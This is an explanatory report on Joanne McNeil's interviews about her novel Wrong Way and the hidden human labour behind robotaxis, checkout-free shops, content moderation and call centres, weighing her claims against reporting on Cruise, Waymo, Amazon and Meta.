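# Joanne McNeil's interviews and talks on Wrong Way, gig work and AI

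## 2018 to early 2023: writing a novel about temp work and a fake driverless car

Joanne McNeil is an American technology critic who has worked as an essayist and journalist for about 20 years. According to her own biography, she grew up in Brockton, Massachusetts, lives in Los Angeles and writes a column on science fiction for *Filmmaker* magazine. Her first book, *Lurking* (2020), is a history of the internet from the perspective of its users rather than its coders and chief executives. Her first novel, *Wrong Way*, came out on 14 November 2023. Its heroine takes a job driving a car that the public believes is driving itself. In interviews since then, McNeil has argued that this trick is less fanciful than it sounds, because companies sell products as automation while badly paid people do part of the work out of customers' sight.

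The novel is about gig work, which people take job by job or on short contracts, usually without the pay guarantees and benefits of employment. It is also about precarity, or living on work and income that can stop at any time. The central product is a robotaxi, a taxi meant to drive itself that riders order through an app.

### The plot

Teresa, the main character of *Wrong Way* (2023), is 48 and lives with her mother because she cannot afford a place of her own. According to Publishers Weekly's review, she has worked as a department-store clerk, bartender and bank teller, among other jobs. After a run of unreliable temp work, a recruiter finds her a contract position at AllOver, a giant technology company with a "social justice-minded mission statement", in the words of FSG Originals' page on the novel. AllOver is launching a fleet of driverless cars for its premium members. Teresa rides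 a shuttle bus from Boston to the company's suburban headquarters with 50 other trainees, and learns there that she will drive one of the cars from a secret compartment inside it, while the passengers believe that nobody is there.

AllOver calls these drivers "seers" and the car a "working prototype". During training, the recruits play chess against what look like robotic ducks, which display their inner workings before the game. Afterwards the recruits learn that a person was sitting behind a pane of fake cogs. McNeil based the scene on the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing "automaton" with a human player inside. AllOver's managers present the old fraud to staff as an inspiration for real inventions.

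The novel is set in 2028. Teresa rather likes the work at first because it is quiet and she no longer has to smile at customers. Later she half-sees what may be a sexual assault in her car and tries to report it, but she can barely get a human administrator to talk to her. By the end she has gone through another traumatic event and is eager to be back at work the next day.

### Five years of drafting

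In the Los Angeles Public Library's *Interview With Author Joanne McNeil*, she says she started the novel in the summer of 2018, a day or a few days after handing in the manuscript of *Lurking*. She had got used to sitting at a desk and typing for hours and did not want to lose the habit. By the autumn of 2019 she had a complete, novel-length draft. She thought it was "not very good", but it contained some of the characters and scenes she kept.

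McNeil planned to revise the draft in the spring of 2020, after the book tour for *Lurking*, but the pandemic ended that plan. The story relied on Boston's housing crisis, and in the summer of 2020 the students who normally fill the Allston neighbourhood stayed away, so studio apartments there rented for only about $1,200 a month. McNeil was writing about 2028 and no longer had a firm enough sense of the future to continue. She put the manuscript away for more than a year.

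A commission from the writer Claire L. Evans led McNeil back to the novel. Evans, who didn't know that McNeil had set a novel aside, asked her for a story for *Terraform: Watch/Worlds/Burn*, an anthology she was editing with Brian Merchant. According to Strange Horizons, the anthology's fifty-one stories draw on fiction first published at Vice's technology site Motherboard. McNeil used the assignment to test how much of her novel she remembered, giving its themes a different character and setting, and finished the story in a weekend. After that, the 70,000-word document she had been dreading looked manageable.

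In early 2021, McNeil spent two weeks cutting about a third of the manuscript. The first draft had many characters, but the second stayed close to Teresa. McNeil had also put too much of herself into the early Teresa, who reacted to AllOver more or less as McNeil did, and the character improved once she drew a boundary between them. By then, she noted, Boston rents had returned to "absurdities", so the premise made sense again.

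### Where the jobs came from

McNeil based Teresa mostly on the women she grew up among in Brockton, which she describes as a small working-class New England city. She wanted a heroine who is intelligent and wants a good life but has no drive to be first at anything, a type she seldom found in current fiction. In Our Culture's *Author Spotlight*, an interview from around the time of publication, she said Teresa sees ambition as a kind of greed because it can mean stepping on people.

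McNeil had done such work herself. In the autumn of 2008, during the Great Recession, she was applying for every job she saw on Craigslist, and a call centre hired her to read scripts in a cubicle from 10 to 6. Evans later asked her, in an interview for Pioneer Works' *The New Mechanical Turks*, how the job had affected her view of automation. Looking back after more than a decade, McNeil saw "how replaceable I was", and thought the company would have found it easier to use an automated system instead. This is an early form of the idea behind the hidden driver, in which a person does a job that the employer would rather give to a machine, and works as much like a machine as possible.

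A very similar job appears in the opening chapter, which FSG Originals released as *Read the First Chapter*. Teresa is swimming laps at the local Y, and each lap number reminds her of a job she held at that age. At sixteen she works at the jewellery counter of a department store called Cedars, where she earns about forty dollars in commission on an engagement ring. She promises herself a $56 garnet ring after her tenth such sale, but makes only six and never buys it. At seventeen she works at a convenience store. At eighteen she sells something over the phone, from a script, in a dark, windowless room at a dot-com whose cafeteria serves very good pasta. She then does data entry in Brockton and spends a summer pouring wine at a country club. Several employers ask her for a four-digit code, and she always gives 7485.

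McNeil told the Los Angeles Public Library that people talk about the gig economy "as almost something separate from the rest of working ...". She describes Teresa's dead-end jobs, some of which Teresa left and some of which she lost, before any car appears because she wanted to show how the two are connected. In these jobs, a low-ranking worker watches the people she serves and learns some of their secrets, while they hardly notice her. Teresa has been in this position since she was sixteen, and AllOver makes it literal by putting her in a compartment from which she can see passengers who cannot see her.

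This is a persuasive account of working life, but it blurs the usual distinction between employment and contract work. Teresa was legally an employee in some of her early jobs. At the country club, she had a W-2, the tax form that American employers issue to employees, and made most of her money in tips. At AllOver she is a contractor. Low pay, boredom and job insecurity are common to all her jobs, and McNeil is right that apps did not invent them. But the contract changed, and with it what a worker can claim when something goes wrong.

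The method also had a literary drawback. Kirkus Reviews praised the social observation in *Wrong Way* but complained that readers are more than halfway through before they learn why such an intelligent woman expects so little, and that by then her apathy has slowed the story.

### A job no worse than real ones

McNeil told Our Culture that she wanted to invent gig labour "that wasn't more horrible than exists today". Her benchmark was content moderation, the work of reviewing posts, images and videos to remove what a platform forbids. She told the library that she aimed to match the worst existing gig jobs rather than make the job less bad. Either way, she was avoiding the exaggeration common in dystopian fiction, so readers cannot dismiss the hidden driver's job as worse than anything contractors already do.

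McNeil worked out the details by leaning over a chair in her living room and imagining how someone might steer from inside the car. She asked how a company that "just does not care" would fit out a space the public never sees, and filled it with junk, including a stray Post-it note and some chain mail. She meant the compartment to feel claustrophobic and probably unsafe. The novel's trainers treat it as normal, as she understood moderators' trainers to do, and the worker has to find out alone how unacceptable the job is. The damage is gradual, and McNeil compared it to the boiling frog.

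Her limit governs how bad the work is. It doesn't make the deception itself likely, and McNeil offered no real precedent on the road for a company hiding drivers inside its cars. Her real-world parallel was the remote operator, who advises or directs a driverless car from a distance when it meets trouble. Companies differ on what this person can do. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares the arrangement to phoning a friend, with the car contacting a human for help when it is unsure. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that Waymo's staff do not steer, while staff at the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide can drive a car remotely.

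### New Year's Day in Chandler

The year before publication, while McNeil was making the final copy edits, she kept hearing about two robotaxi companies, Cruise and the Google spin-off Waymo, and grew nervous that real driverless cars would overtake her plot. On a trip to San Francisco she saw driverless cars everywhere. So on 1 January 2023 she took rides in Chandler, Arizona, a Phoenix suburb where the public could already hail a Waymo. She described the day in *Joanne's day riding Waymo Ones*, an issue of her newsletter, also called *Lurking*, that is archived under 2 January.

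It rained that morning, and the app showed that all cars were busy. The rain stopped around lunchtime, and she booked a ride from a Whole Foods to a Target. A second alert notified her that "an autonomous specialist" would accompany her. When the car came, she could make out hands on the wheel through the glare of the windshield. A recorded voice greeted her by name while the driver sat silent. He drove the entire way by hand, following directions on a phone. When she asked why, he said they were short-staffed for the holiday and had not had time to set up the autonomous mode. When she asked about the weather, she was not sure whether he answered "no" or "I don't know."

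For the second ride, McNeil picked a coffee shop two miles away, since nearly everything else she could find inside the geofence, the mapped boundary within which the service runs, was a Starbucks. A different man was driving, again by hand. He told her that Waymo never gives reasons, but he guessed it was the weather. He also said that he normally worked remotely, and that if she tried again the next day there would probably be no test driver in the car. The coffee shop had gone out of business. Her third car, to the farthest Starbucks, arrived within a minute with the first driver at the wheel. She was a little embarrassed because he could now see that she was just riding around.

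Then the rain returned and the cars were "busy" again. A customer-service representative promised that service would resume in fifteen minutes but did not answer when McNeil asked whether the weather was to blame. The last car took 40 minutes to arrive. Its driver, the third she met, told her that none of the cars were operating autonomously that day because of puddles, but that they might the next day if the roads dried fast enough.

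The car did not drive itself on any of the four rides, which had three different drivers. The most likely cause is the weather. The first driver's explanation is odd, since putting a driver in every car takes more staff, unless he meant that the people who prepare the autonomous mode were away. The other two drivers pointed to rain, and the service seems to have stopped whenever it rained. Weeks earlier, Waymo (2022) had listed reflections from wet roads and droplets on sensors among its cars' difficulties. A Chandler resident had complained of the same weakness during an earlier phase of the service, as The Drive reported in *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Are Getting Confused by Rain, Passenger Says*.

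McNeil called the experience "creepy". She wanted to know why the company did not tell riders that people drive the cars in the rain, and why it had "clearly" instructed the drivers to act invisible. The first complaint is fair, though the company had at least announced in the app that a specialist would be on board, but not that he would be driving. She inferred the instruction from the drivers' silence. None of the three mentioned it, and all of them answered her questions.

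McNeil wrote that Phoenix gets about eight inches of rain a year and that "this was an atypical day". Her later accounts were less careful. She told Our Culture that the rain was rare, but left out the drivers' remarks that the next day might be different, and said the trip had "confirmed my suspicions" that the cars work a little and have many glitches. For Pioneer Works she shortened the account to a rule about Waymos in San Francisco and Phoenix: "They do not go out in the rain." In Chandler, however, people had driven them on wet roads between showers.

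McNeil's four rides amount to a single observation of how often a Waymo drives itself, because they shared one afternoon, one fleet and one weather system, on a day when the cars were unlikely to be driving themselves. Other passengers had a different experience in the same suburbs. Duffy (2021), in *We spent two days riding Waymo's driverless taxis*, described a fifth ride of the day that was uneventful except for a rubber bear mask left behind by an earlier passenger. The only human help was a voice on the intercom. Two weeks before McNeil's trip, Waymo (2022) had opened rides between Phoenix's airport and its downtown to the public with "no one behind the wheel".

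The trip is better evidence on the narrower question of who keeps such a service running when the software cannot. McNeil met three drivers, each sitting in plain view in the front seat. She learned that Waymo had people who could drive a whole booked trip, that it sent them out without telling riders what they would be doing, and that at least one of them usually did his job from somewhere else. HOLO's *Joanne McNeil Reminds Us Driverless Cars Are Not So Driverless* (2023) calls the rides field research, but they came too late to shape the novel. McNeil had already invented its hidden driver, and the copy edits were done the previous year.

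## Late 2023 to spring 2024: the interviews around the book's release

The drivers McNeil met in Chandler sat in plain view, but in interviews around the book's publication she argued that most of the people who keep AI products running are out of sight, and that the hidden driver in her novel fairly represents their position. She made this argument at greatest length to the Los Angeles Public Library and to Claire Evans at Pioneer Works.

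### Why the failures come back to people

McNeil told the library that people in the AI world respond to any criticism by saying the critic doesn't understand the technology. In her view, anyone who does understand it knows how it fails, and the failures "always come back to human labor". Companies build AI to replicate something a person would do, so they need people's work as training data, the examples from which the software learns. They need people again when the software can't do the task.

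The claim about training data holds for any system that learns from human examples. The claim about filling gaps depends on how often the software gets stuck, and McNeil gave no figures for that. Software that gets stuck once an hour needs a large staff, but hardly anyone is needed if it gets stuck once a year. A company can also leave the gap unfilled and give the customer a bad answer.

Her example at Pioneer Works was content moderation, where a company can't do that. Facebook and Google rely on contract workers "in some little office park in the southwest, or in the Philippines". McNeil thought AI would probably never be reliable enough to catch images of child exploitation by itself. It can do a little of the work, but a miss is so serious for the company that it will always keep some people on the job. This version of the argument holds even if the software rarely fails, and it also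 applies to a car, which can kill someone.

Evans added that companies excuse the arrangement by calling the workers stopgaps who will be phased out once the technology catches up. She said that in the novel and in reality it never does, and meanwhile people pretend to be machines without any real labour protections. "Always" and "never" are predictions, though, and neither woman offered a way to tell a permanent stopgap from one that a company will no longer need in ten years.

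McNeil half expected science-fiction readers to accuse her of writing "soft" science fiction, the kind that is imprecise about its technology, but she considered the book "an accurate depiction of how an AI product goes to market".

### The chess player in the cabinet

Evans introduced the interview with the word "fauxtomation", which the writer and filmmaker Astra Taylor coined for this kind of pretence in a 2018 essay for *Logic* magazine. Taylor defined it as a process that "renders invisible human labor" so that machines seem smarter than they are. Evans's everyday example was the chat window on a furniture shop's website, where the customer can't tell whether a person, a machine, or a person pretending to be a machine is typing. She also included the workers who listen to recordings from the voice assistants Siri and Alexa to improve software that companies then sell back to the people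 they recorded.

Jathan Sadowski, a scholar of technology and capitalism, wrote in the same year about "Potemkin AI", his name for services that claim to run on advanced software while people do the work out of sight. The name refers to the sham villages that, according to legend, Grigory Potemkin put up to impress Catherine the Great. Taylor's term emphasizes the worker who disappears, while Sadowski's emphasizes the façade and the people it fools, and both fit AllOver's car. Sadowski co-hosts the podcast *This Machine Kills*, on which McNeil was a guest on 26 November 2023.

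Wolfgang von Kempelen first showed the Mechanical Turk, the model for the novel's robot ducks, at the Habsburg court in 1770. Before a game, he opened the cabinet doors so that spectators could inspect the clockwork. People at AllOver credit the Turk with the telephone, on the grounds that Alexander Graham Bell believed the machine was real. McNeil said she was imitating how a technology company would use such history, naming parts of its building after Alan Turing and placing itself in a line of "absolute greats".

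She was most interested in Amazon's decision to name a real business after the hoax. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, people do small online tasks for small payments. McNeil called it "incredibly exploitative" and thought Amazon had chosen the name without irony. She is probably wrong about the irony, since Amazon advertised the service as "artificial artificial intelligence". Amazon told its customers that people were doing the work, which AllOver never does.

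Technology companies like to cite science fiction as inspiration, and some pay its authors. McNeil wanted to write a book the companies couldn't use that way, so "every scene comes back to revealing the fraud". Evans predicted that some clueless chief executive would cite it anyway.

The Turk's machinery played no chess at all, whereas modern services usually divide the task between software and people. McNeil came close to calling all automation a fraud, which overlooks this difference. Whether a service is deceptive depends on how the work is divided and what the company tells its customers. In November 2023, the public learned in unusual detail how one service divided the work.

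### What Cruise's workers were doing

McNeil told Evans that real driverless cars work much like content moderation. The remote operators may have no steering wheel, she said, but they "press buttons and take control of a car remotely when it gets stuck". She included them in an "AI underclass" that every AI application relies on.

A few days later, on 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered General Motors' Cruise to take its driverless cars off the road, suspending its permits immediately (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco had hit a pedestrian, thrown her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car ran her over, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over to the kerb. In its order, the department objected to this manoeuvre, which may have injured the woman further, and to an omission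 by Cruise that hindered its review. According to The Star's *The very slow restart of GM's Cruise driverless car business* (2024), the department accused Cruise of leaving the dragging out of the video it first supplied. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole recording.

On 3 November, The New York Times' *G.M.'s Cruise Moved Fast in the Driverless Race. It Got Ugly* (2023) brought up remote operators, which neither objection had concerned. DSHR's Blog's *Robotaxi Economics* (2023) quotes figures showing that workers intervened to assist the cars every 2.5 to five miles and that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers for each of its 400 vehicles.

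McNeil took the report as confirmation. She told Our Culture that remote operators turned out to be "heavily involved in the process of driving" these cars. She told the library it was "stunning" that Cruise had put such a vehicle on streets with pedestrians and children while its founder talked about how much safer self-driving cars are. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had a similar reaction. In *Could Cruise be the Theranos of AI?*, he compared the company to the blood-testing firm that sold a technology it did not have, and agreed with the roboticist Rodney Brooks that "autonomous" barely applied. But he stressed that nobody outside Cruise yet knew what the workers did when they intervened.

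Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied that Sunday on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. His comment is quoted in Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*. He wrote that the cars were in contact with remote assistance for 2–4% of the time they were driving themselves. He said the Times figure counted how often a car opened a session, and cars often did so before it was clear they needed help, so many sessions ended before a human had looked. Many others were quick requests for confirmation, and a few took longer because staff had to guide the car through a tricky spot. He believed the figure of 1.5 workers included those who cleaned, charged and maintained the fleet.

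A spokeswoman added that a car opened a session every four to five miles, that staff answered over 98% of sessions within three seconds, and that there was roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. In Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*, she describes the assistant as "providing wayfinding intel" to the car, "not controlling it remotely".

These numbers are at least consistent with each other. Assuming a car averages 10 miles an hour in city traffic, it covers four to five miles in 24 to 30 minutes. If it spends 2–4% of that time in a session, the average session lasts between half a minute and a little over a minute, so some must have run well beyond the few seconds that Vogt emphasised. An assistant responsible for 15 to 20 cars would have had a session open for between 30% and 80% of a shift, which is busy but possible.

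The ratio also makes the figure of 1.5 workers per car less dramatic. Even if Cruise employed five people for every assistant's seat, to cover nights, weekends and holidays, that would be only a quarter or a third of an assistant per car. Most of the staff must have been doing other work, as Vogt said, and passengers already expect people to do some of it, such as cleaning the cars.

### Driverless in name only?

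By Cruise's figures, its cars did not work like AllOver's in *Wrong Way*. AllOver's seer drives one car for the whole trip, while Cruise's cars spent at least 96% of their driverless time with no remote assistance session open. McNeil was right that remote workers press buttons and help with stuck cars but, if the spokeswoman's description is accurate, wrong that they take control. That description came only from the company, and Cruise had not answered Gizmodo's question about what kinds of control an assistant had over a car when Gizmodo published.

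"Autonomous" is harder to defend than "driverless", because it suggests that the car needs no human help. Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT, gave a better description to Andrew Hawkins, the Verge's transport editor, who quotes it in *Robotaxi companies have a serious trust issue*: "a highly automated system with periodic human intervention". The phrase is clumsy, but it fits both the Times report and Vogt's reply. It fits less well with McNeil's Esquire interview, where, in an extract in RealClearBooks' *The False Promise of Driverless Cars*, she describes the industry's products as "bizarre and usually non-functional technologies".

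In the same interview, which HOLO quoted on publication day, McNeil asked whether anyone would feel safer for knowing how often a person intervenes in these cars. "I certainly don't," she said. Frequent requests for help do suggest that the software is often uncertain. But a passenger could reasonably prefer a car that requests help too often to one that does so too seldom, and the accident of 2 October supports that preference. Engineers whom Cruise hired to study it found that the software had detected the pedestrian but classified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over with her underneath, which did the worst of the damage. McNeil's worry about children has better support. The Intercept obtained internal documents and, according to Michigan Public (2023), reported that Cruise's cars had difficulty detecting children.

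Robotaxis are meant to save the driver's wage, so the remote staff also raised a question about money. DSHR's Blog calculated that a Cruise car with 1.5 workers cost $306 a day in equipment and staff, while an Uber driver earned $144 a day. Raj Rajkumar, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Hawkins that there was now potentially one remote operator for each car, likely on better pay than a cab driver. If one assistant serves 15 to 20 cars, though, remote help would cost only about a dollar an hour per car at the blog's wage of $18 an hour. Cruise would still have to pay cleaners and mechanics, but Vogt expected that cost to fall as the fleet grew. The robocar writer Brad Templeton also took the company's side, arguing in Brad Ideas' *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* that the requests for help were not a safety matter and did not hurt the commercial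 case.

McNeil's complaint is strongest on secrecy. Scott had already reported Vogt's views on human oversight in 2022, in *Self-Driving Cars May Always Need Human Attention, Cruise CEO Says*, and Marcus wrote that everyone in the field knew remote operators existed. But Marcus was shocked by how often they were involved, and no rule required Cruise or its competitors to publish that. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon, told Hawkins that companies tend to report only what regulators require or what makes them look good. The public learned Cruise's figures because someone had talked to the Times and the chief executive had chosen to argue on a forum.

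By then Cruise had stopped driverless operations across the country, and Vogt announced his resignation on 20 November, according to Fortune (2023). The company pushed out nine other executives and laid off a quarter of its workforce. It attempted a cautious return in the spring of 2024, but on 10 December GM (2024) announced that it would no longer fund the robotaxi work. Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024) put GM's investment since 2016 at more than $10 billion.

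Cruise lost its permits because of a crash and the company's account of it. GM blamed the time and money it would need to expand, as well as "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market", which suggests that GM expected other companies to succeed with the same kind of product. The record doesn't support the idea that hidden workers brought the company down.

### Who wants a car without a driver

McNeil also told Evans that the very rich will keep their chauffeurs, because a person at the wheel of the Rolls-Royce is a mark of status. She expected self-driving cars to attract the upper middle class instead, since "bearing witness to the working class reminds them of their own uncertain futures". She was interested in the discomfort people feel around those who have less, whereas fiction often shows the awkwardness of dealing with someone who has what you want.

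McNeil offered no evidence for this beyond observation, and riders have more ordinary reasons to want an empty front seat, such as quiet or fear of a strange driver late at night. But the theory helps explain AllOver, whose premium members pay partly to believe that the car has no driver. A cheaper or faster ride with a visible driver would not give them that belief.

Teresa can see her passengers while she stays hidden, and Evans suggested that this might be the first power she has ever had. McNeil was more doubtful. She said people behave differently in front of a camera because they can't control what becomes of the recording. Parents who don't respect their nanny may behave worse in front of her than in front of a surveillance camera because, although she witnesses as much as the camera does, they don't expect anything to come of it.

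This is why the possible assault in Teresa's car matters so much in the novel. McNeil told Our Culture that Teresa's attempt to report it meets a system "running out the clock on you". She was writing while the Me Too movement was prominent, and had been thinking about incidents that would never become public scandals but still hurt the people involved, including witnesses. Teresa pursues her report partly because she realises that watching has traumatised her. She likes the privacy of the compartment, but it also means that no colleague or passenger can back her up.

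### Slogans, buses and antitrust

Teresa nevertheless comes to believe in AllOver. Its chief executive, Falconer Guidry, has written a book called *Holistic Apex*, and at the end of the novel she is glad to have reached her own holistic apex. McNeil based Guidry largely on Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey, after reading many interviews with him. She told the library that his charisma seemed genuine, and told Evans that he stood for nothing except charming whoever was in front of him. The notes to *The Human Side of the AI Underclass w/ Joanne McNeil* (2023), a 30 November episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, add two more models: Holacracy, a management system that replaces bosses with self-governing teams, and Dan Price, a Seattle chief executive who became famous for setting a $70,000 minimum salary at his company.

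Guidry also grew out of a thought experiment. McNeil imagined Elon Musk doing everything he does now while posting slogans from the Democratic Socialists of America, such as "every billionaire is a policy failure". She expected Silicon Valley's politics in 2028 to sound like that, with "the same plunder, but different language about it". She told Our Culture that some founders already say they want to solve capitalism but will not take the obvious step of giving their money away. Price does not quite fit this description, because he did raise the wages. In late 2023 Musk, the best-known technology billionaire, was also moving in the other direction politically, which McNeil acknowledged by describing him as "alt-right".

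McNeil said people accept such companies because governments have invested so little in public services that private firms step in, and people must accept the firms' terms or go without. In a region with poor public transport, Uber may once have made good sense. By the time the benefits are less obvious, she said, "they've snagged you" and your routine depends on the app. AllOver likewise promises streets that are friendlier to pedestrians while putting its own growth above everything else. Since nobody else is offering to build a better world, Teresa can believe that the service will lead to one.

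McNeil did not expect customers to break this dependence by leaving. She told Evans that a company as large as Meta will not just fall out of favour, and that she saw no change coming without antitrust action or rules strict enough to make targeted advertising "basically impossible". Cruise is a small example in her favour. Public irritation with its cars had built up for months, but they kept running until a state agency suspended the permits, though advertising businesses don't need permits of that kind. McNeil recalled that while she was drafting the novel, there was still some energy behind the idea that technology companies had grown too powerful. By late 2023 that energy had stalled, and she was worried by people's "broader nonchalance" about generative AI.

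## 2024: from driverless cars to generative AI

By the summer of 2024 McNeil was applying the argument of *Wrong Way* to generative AI, systems trained on large collections of human work to produce text, images or sound. On 14 June she gave a half-hour talk, with visuals by the studio Estampa, at Sónar+D, the digital-culture programme of Barcelona's Sónar music festival. According to Sónar's programme entry, *Stories from the AI Underclass*, she would show how tools meant to make life easier benefit from "uncosted labour" and make work more alienating for much of the world. Sónar (2024) paired her with the writer Tim Maughan and promised a look at AI's effect on literature.

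The festival wrote both descriptions in advance, so they are weak evidence of what she said on stage. A long interview from the same week is more useful. It apparently first ran in the Spanish daily El Mundo, and is available as IIE's *La gran farsa de las nuevas tecnologías al descubierto* (2024), a September repost that omits the names of the newspaper and the journalist. McNeil spoke by video call from Los Angeles, presumably in English, so her words here have been translated into Spanish and back.

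### Who belongs to the underclass

McNeil began with a more elaborate account of her rides in Chandler than she had given before. In this version, it rained for a week instead of a day, and the driver who had told her that he normally worked remotely sat in "a kind of call centre", pressing buttons when a car reported a fault. She offered him as an example of the AI underclass she had described in 2023, along with Facebook's content moderators and the people who write scripts for chatbots.

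In all these jobs, the customer deals with what looks like software while an unseen person supplies some of the judgement or the words. McNeil compared the way these workers watch customers to the way a drone pilot watches people. The worker sees someone at close range who doesn't know that the worker exists or may be able to solve their problem. McNeil called this experience "very disturbing", and Teresa has it in the compartment.

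The jobs differ more in how easily a company can do without them. Remote operators must be on call for as long as cars get stuck. A chatbot's scriptwriter finishes before the customer arrives and has little to do if a language model composes the replies, though the model's maker may hire other people to write and grade sample answers. Pay varies too. Raj Rajkumar had guessed that Cruise's remote operators earned more than cab drivers, whereas Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, describes the moderators at Sama, Meta's longtime contractor in Africa, as minimally paid. "Underclass" fits the moderators better than the operators, but customers don't know about any of these workers.

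### Amazon's checkout-free shops

Her next example was the Amazon grocery shop where customers picked up what they wanted and left. She recalled that it had turned out to rely on a lot of people watching the shop. Amazon had recently said, in April 2024, that it was removing the system, called Just Walk Out, from its American supermarkets, and an old report about the system's staff had gone viral.

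That report was The Information's *How Amazon’s Big Bet on ‘Just Walk Out’ Stumbled*, from May 2023. In Just Walk Out shops, cameras and sensors register which shopper takes which item, and software works out the bill. According to The Information's later restatement of its findings, Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India in mid-2022 who labelled images and videos to train the software and double-checked some transactions. Amazon disputed the number of people but agreed that staff did both kinds of work. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* gives a figure of about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales, against a target of 20 to 50, and this figure caused most of the controversy.

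Amazon (2024) said reports that reviewers were "watching from afar" were erroneous. It said its staff labelled shopping data and did not watch live video to produce receipts. Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, gave Del Rey (2024) a fuller answer in *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech*. He said people did check a small share of sessions as part of producing the receipt, typically when the software's confidence was low or close to the threshold, but he would not say how small that share was. He thought the figure of 700 "sounds high". Amazon had labelled a large portion of the early transactions in its bigger shops, he said, but it did so afterwards and for training.

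McNeil was right that the shops needed many people, and that they looked at footage of customers who didn't know about them. But the evidence doesn't fully support her picture of staff minding the shop remotely. This affects her wider argument, because a shop that relies on live watchers needs more of them as customers increase, while labelling work can shrink as the software improves.

In January 2026 Amazon announced that it would close all its Go and Fresh shops, admitting that it had not found "the right economic model" for them. But by then other businesses were using Just Walk Out in more than 360 places, up from about 140 in April 2024. That expansion would be hard to pay for at 700 reviews per 1,000 sales, so the rate has probably fallen a long way, though nobody outside Amazon can check.

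### How far Meta has automated moderation

Content moderation is a better test, because McNeil had predicted to Pioneer Works that companies would always have "some humans" doing it.

In March 2026 Facebook's owner, Meta, announced that it was bringing in more advanced AI systems to moderate its apps. By June, AI was doing half of its content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). That headline overstates the plan by presenting a share of certain work as a share of the staff. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, says that Meta wanted AI to take over more than 90% of the review workload for specific content formats by the end of the year.

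*Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the Guardian's report of 25 November, in which employees described "skeleton teams", some of them cut by half or two-thirds. Employees also said that the AI systems missed nuance, particularly outside English, and took down posts that broke no rule, while users found it harder to reach anyone who could fix a mistake. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations.

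Both accounts can be true, because Meta's figures are averages, and an average can improve while decisions in less widely spoken languages get worse. A wrong decision also does more harm when nobody is left to review appeals.

McNeil's prediction has held so far, but it requires only "some humans," so it would still hold if a company dismissed most of its moderators. Her reasoning, that no company could risk missing an image of child exploitation, has held up less well. Platforms have long caught known images of this kind automatically by matching them against databases of digital fingerprints. New material is much harder to catch, and Harrison Dupré reports that Meta has failed to remove AI-generated videos of child abuse even after users reported them. If so, Meta tolerates more misses than McNeil thought a company could.

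Heer quotes the journalist Charles Arthur, who says people disapprove when moderation traumatises workers, but also complain about lost jobs and accountability when AI does it instead. McNeil's complaint was about how companies treat the people they employ. Dismissing those people does not answer it, and can shrink the underclass without making anyone in it better off.

### Call centres

The same question arises about McNeil's own former job reading scripts in a call centre. She told the Spanish interviewer that she used to try to depart from the script, and that the job was "soul-crushing" because she and the caller could have no human exchange, even though two people were on the line.

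Revelio Labs (October 2026), a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that global call center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, which suggests but does not prove that chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries the firm studied, half of the workers who left call center jobs found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less money.

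The industry has instead grown in the Philippines, one of its main centres. The Straits Times (November 2026), in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, cites the national industry association's figure of about 60,000 jobs added in 2025. The association also counts other outsourced office work, so some of those jobs may not be in call centres. Companies may also be moving calls to cheaper countries while automating them, in which case both reports are right.

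McNeil was probably right that a machine would have suited her old employer better. But a fall of about 5% in nearly three years is slow for a job that consists of reading from a screen. Those who moved on were paid less, so a soul-crushing job may be the best one available.

### Pay that starts well

McNeil said the new AI jobs need only a reasonable hourly wage. She doubted that such a wage would last, given what had happened to Uber's drivers and Instacart's grocery shoppers. Such work, she said, is flexible and relatively well paid when it first appears, but it gradually becomes harder to earn the same amount. By then, workers who have done it for a while struggle to start again elsewhere, and people in the city are used to the company's service.

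The evidence on pay mostly supports her. *The Online Platform Economy in 2018* (Farrell, Greig and Hamoudi, 2018) used American bank records to show that the average monthly income of people driving for apps fell by 53% between 2013 and 2017. Part of that fall may reflect newer drivers working fewer hours. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by analysing 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in Britain. After Uber introduced variable pricing, hourly pay fell, the company's cut grew and drivers spent longer waiting for work. The drivers had volunteered their data to a project involving union organisers, so they may not be typical. In 2023, Instacart lowered its minimum payment for a batch of orders from $7 to $4.

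This can happen without a company cutting its rates. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2017), two of whom worked for Uber, found in *Labor Market Equilibration* that when Uber raised fares in a city, drivers' hourly earnings rose for some weeks and then returned to their previous level. The higher fares drew in more driving, since anyone can join, and each driver waited longer between passengers.

McNeil's claim that the work is hard to leave is weaker. In *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy*, Cook, Diamond and colleagues (2021) studied more than a million American Uber drivers and found that 65% of the men and about 77% of the women had stopped driving within six months. The minority who stay do a large share of the driving, and they may still be trapped, especially if they borrowed money for a car.

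### What the screenwriters won

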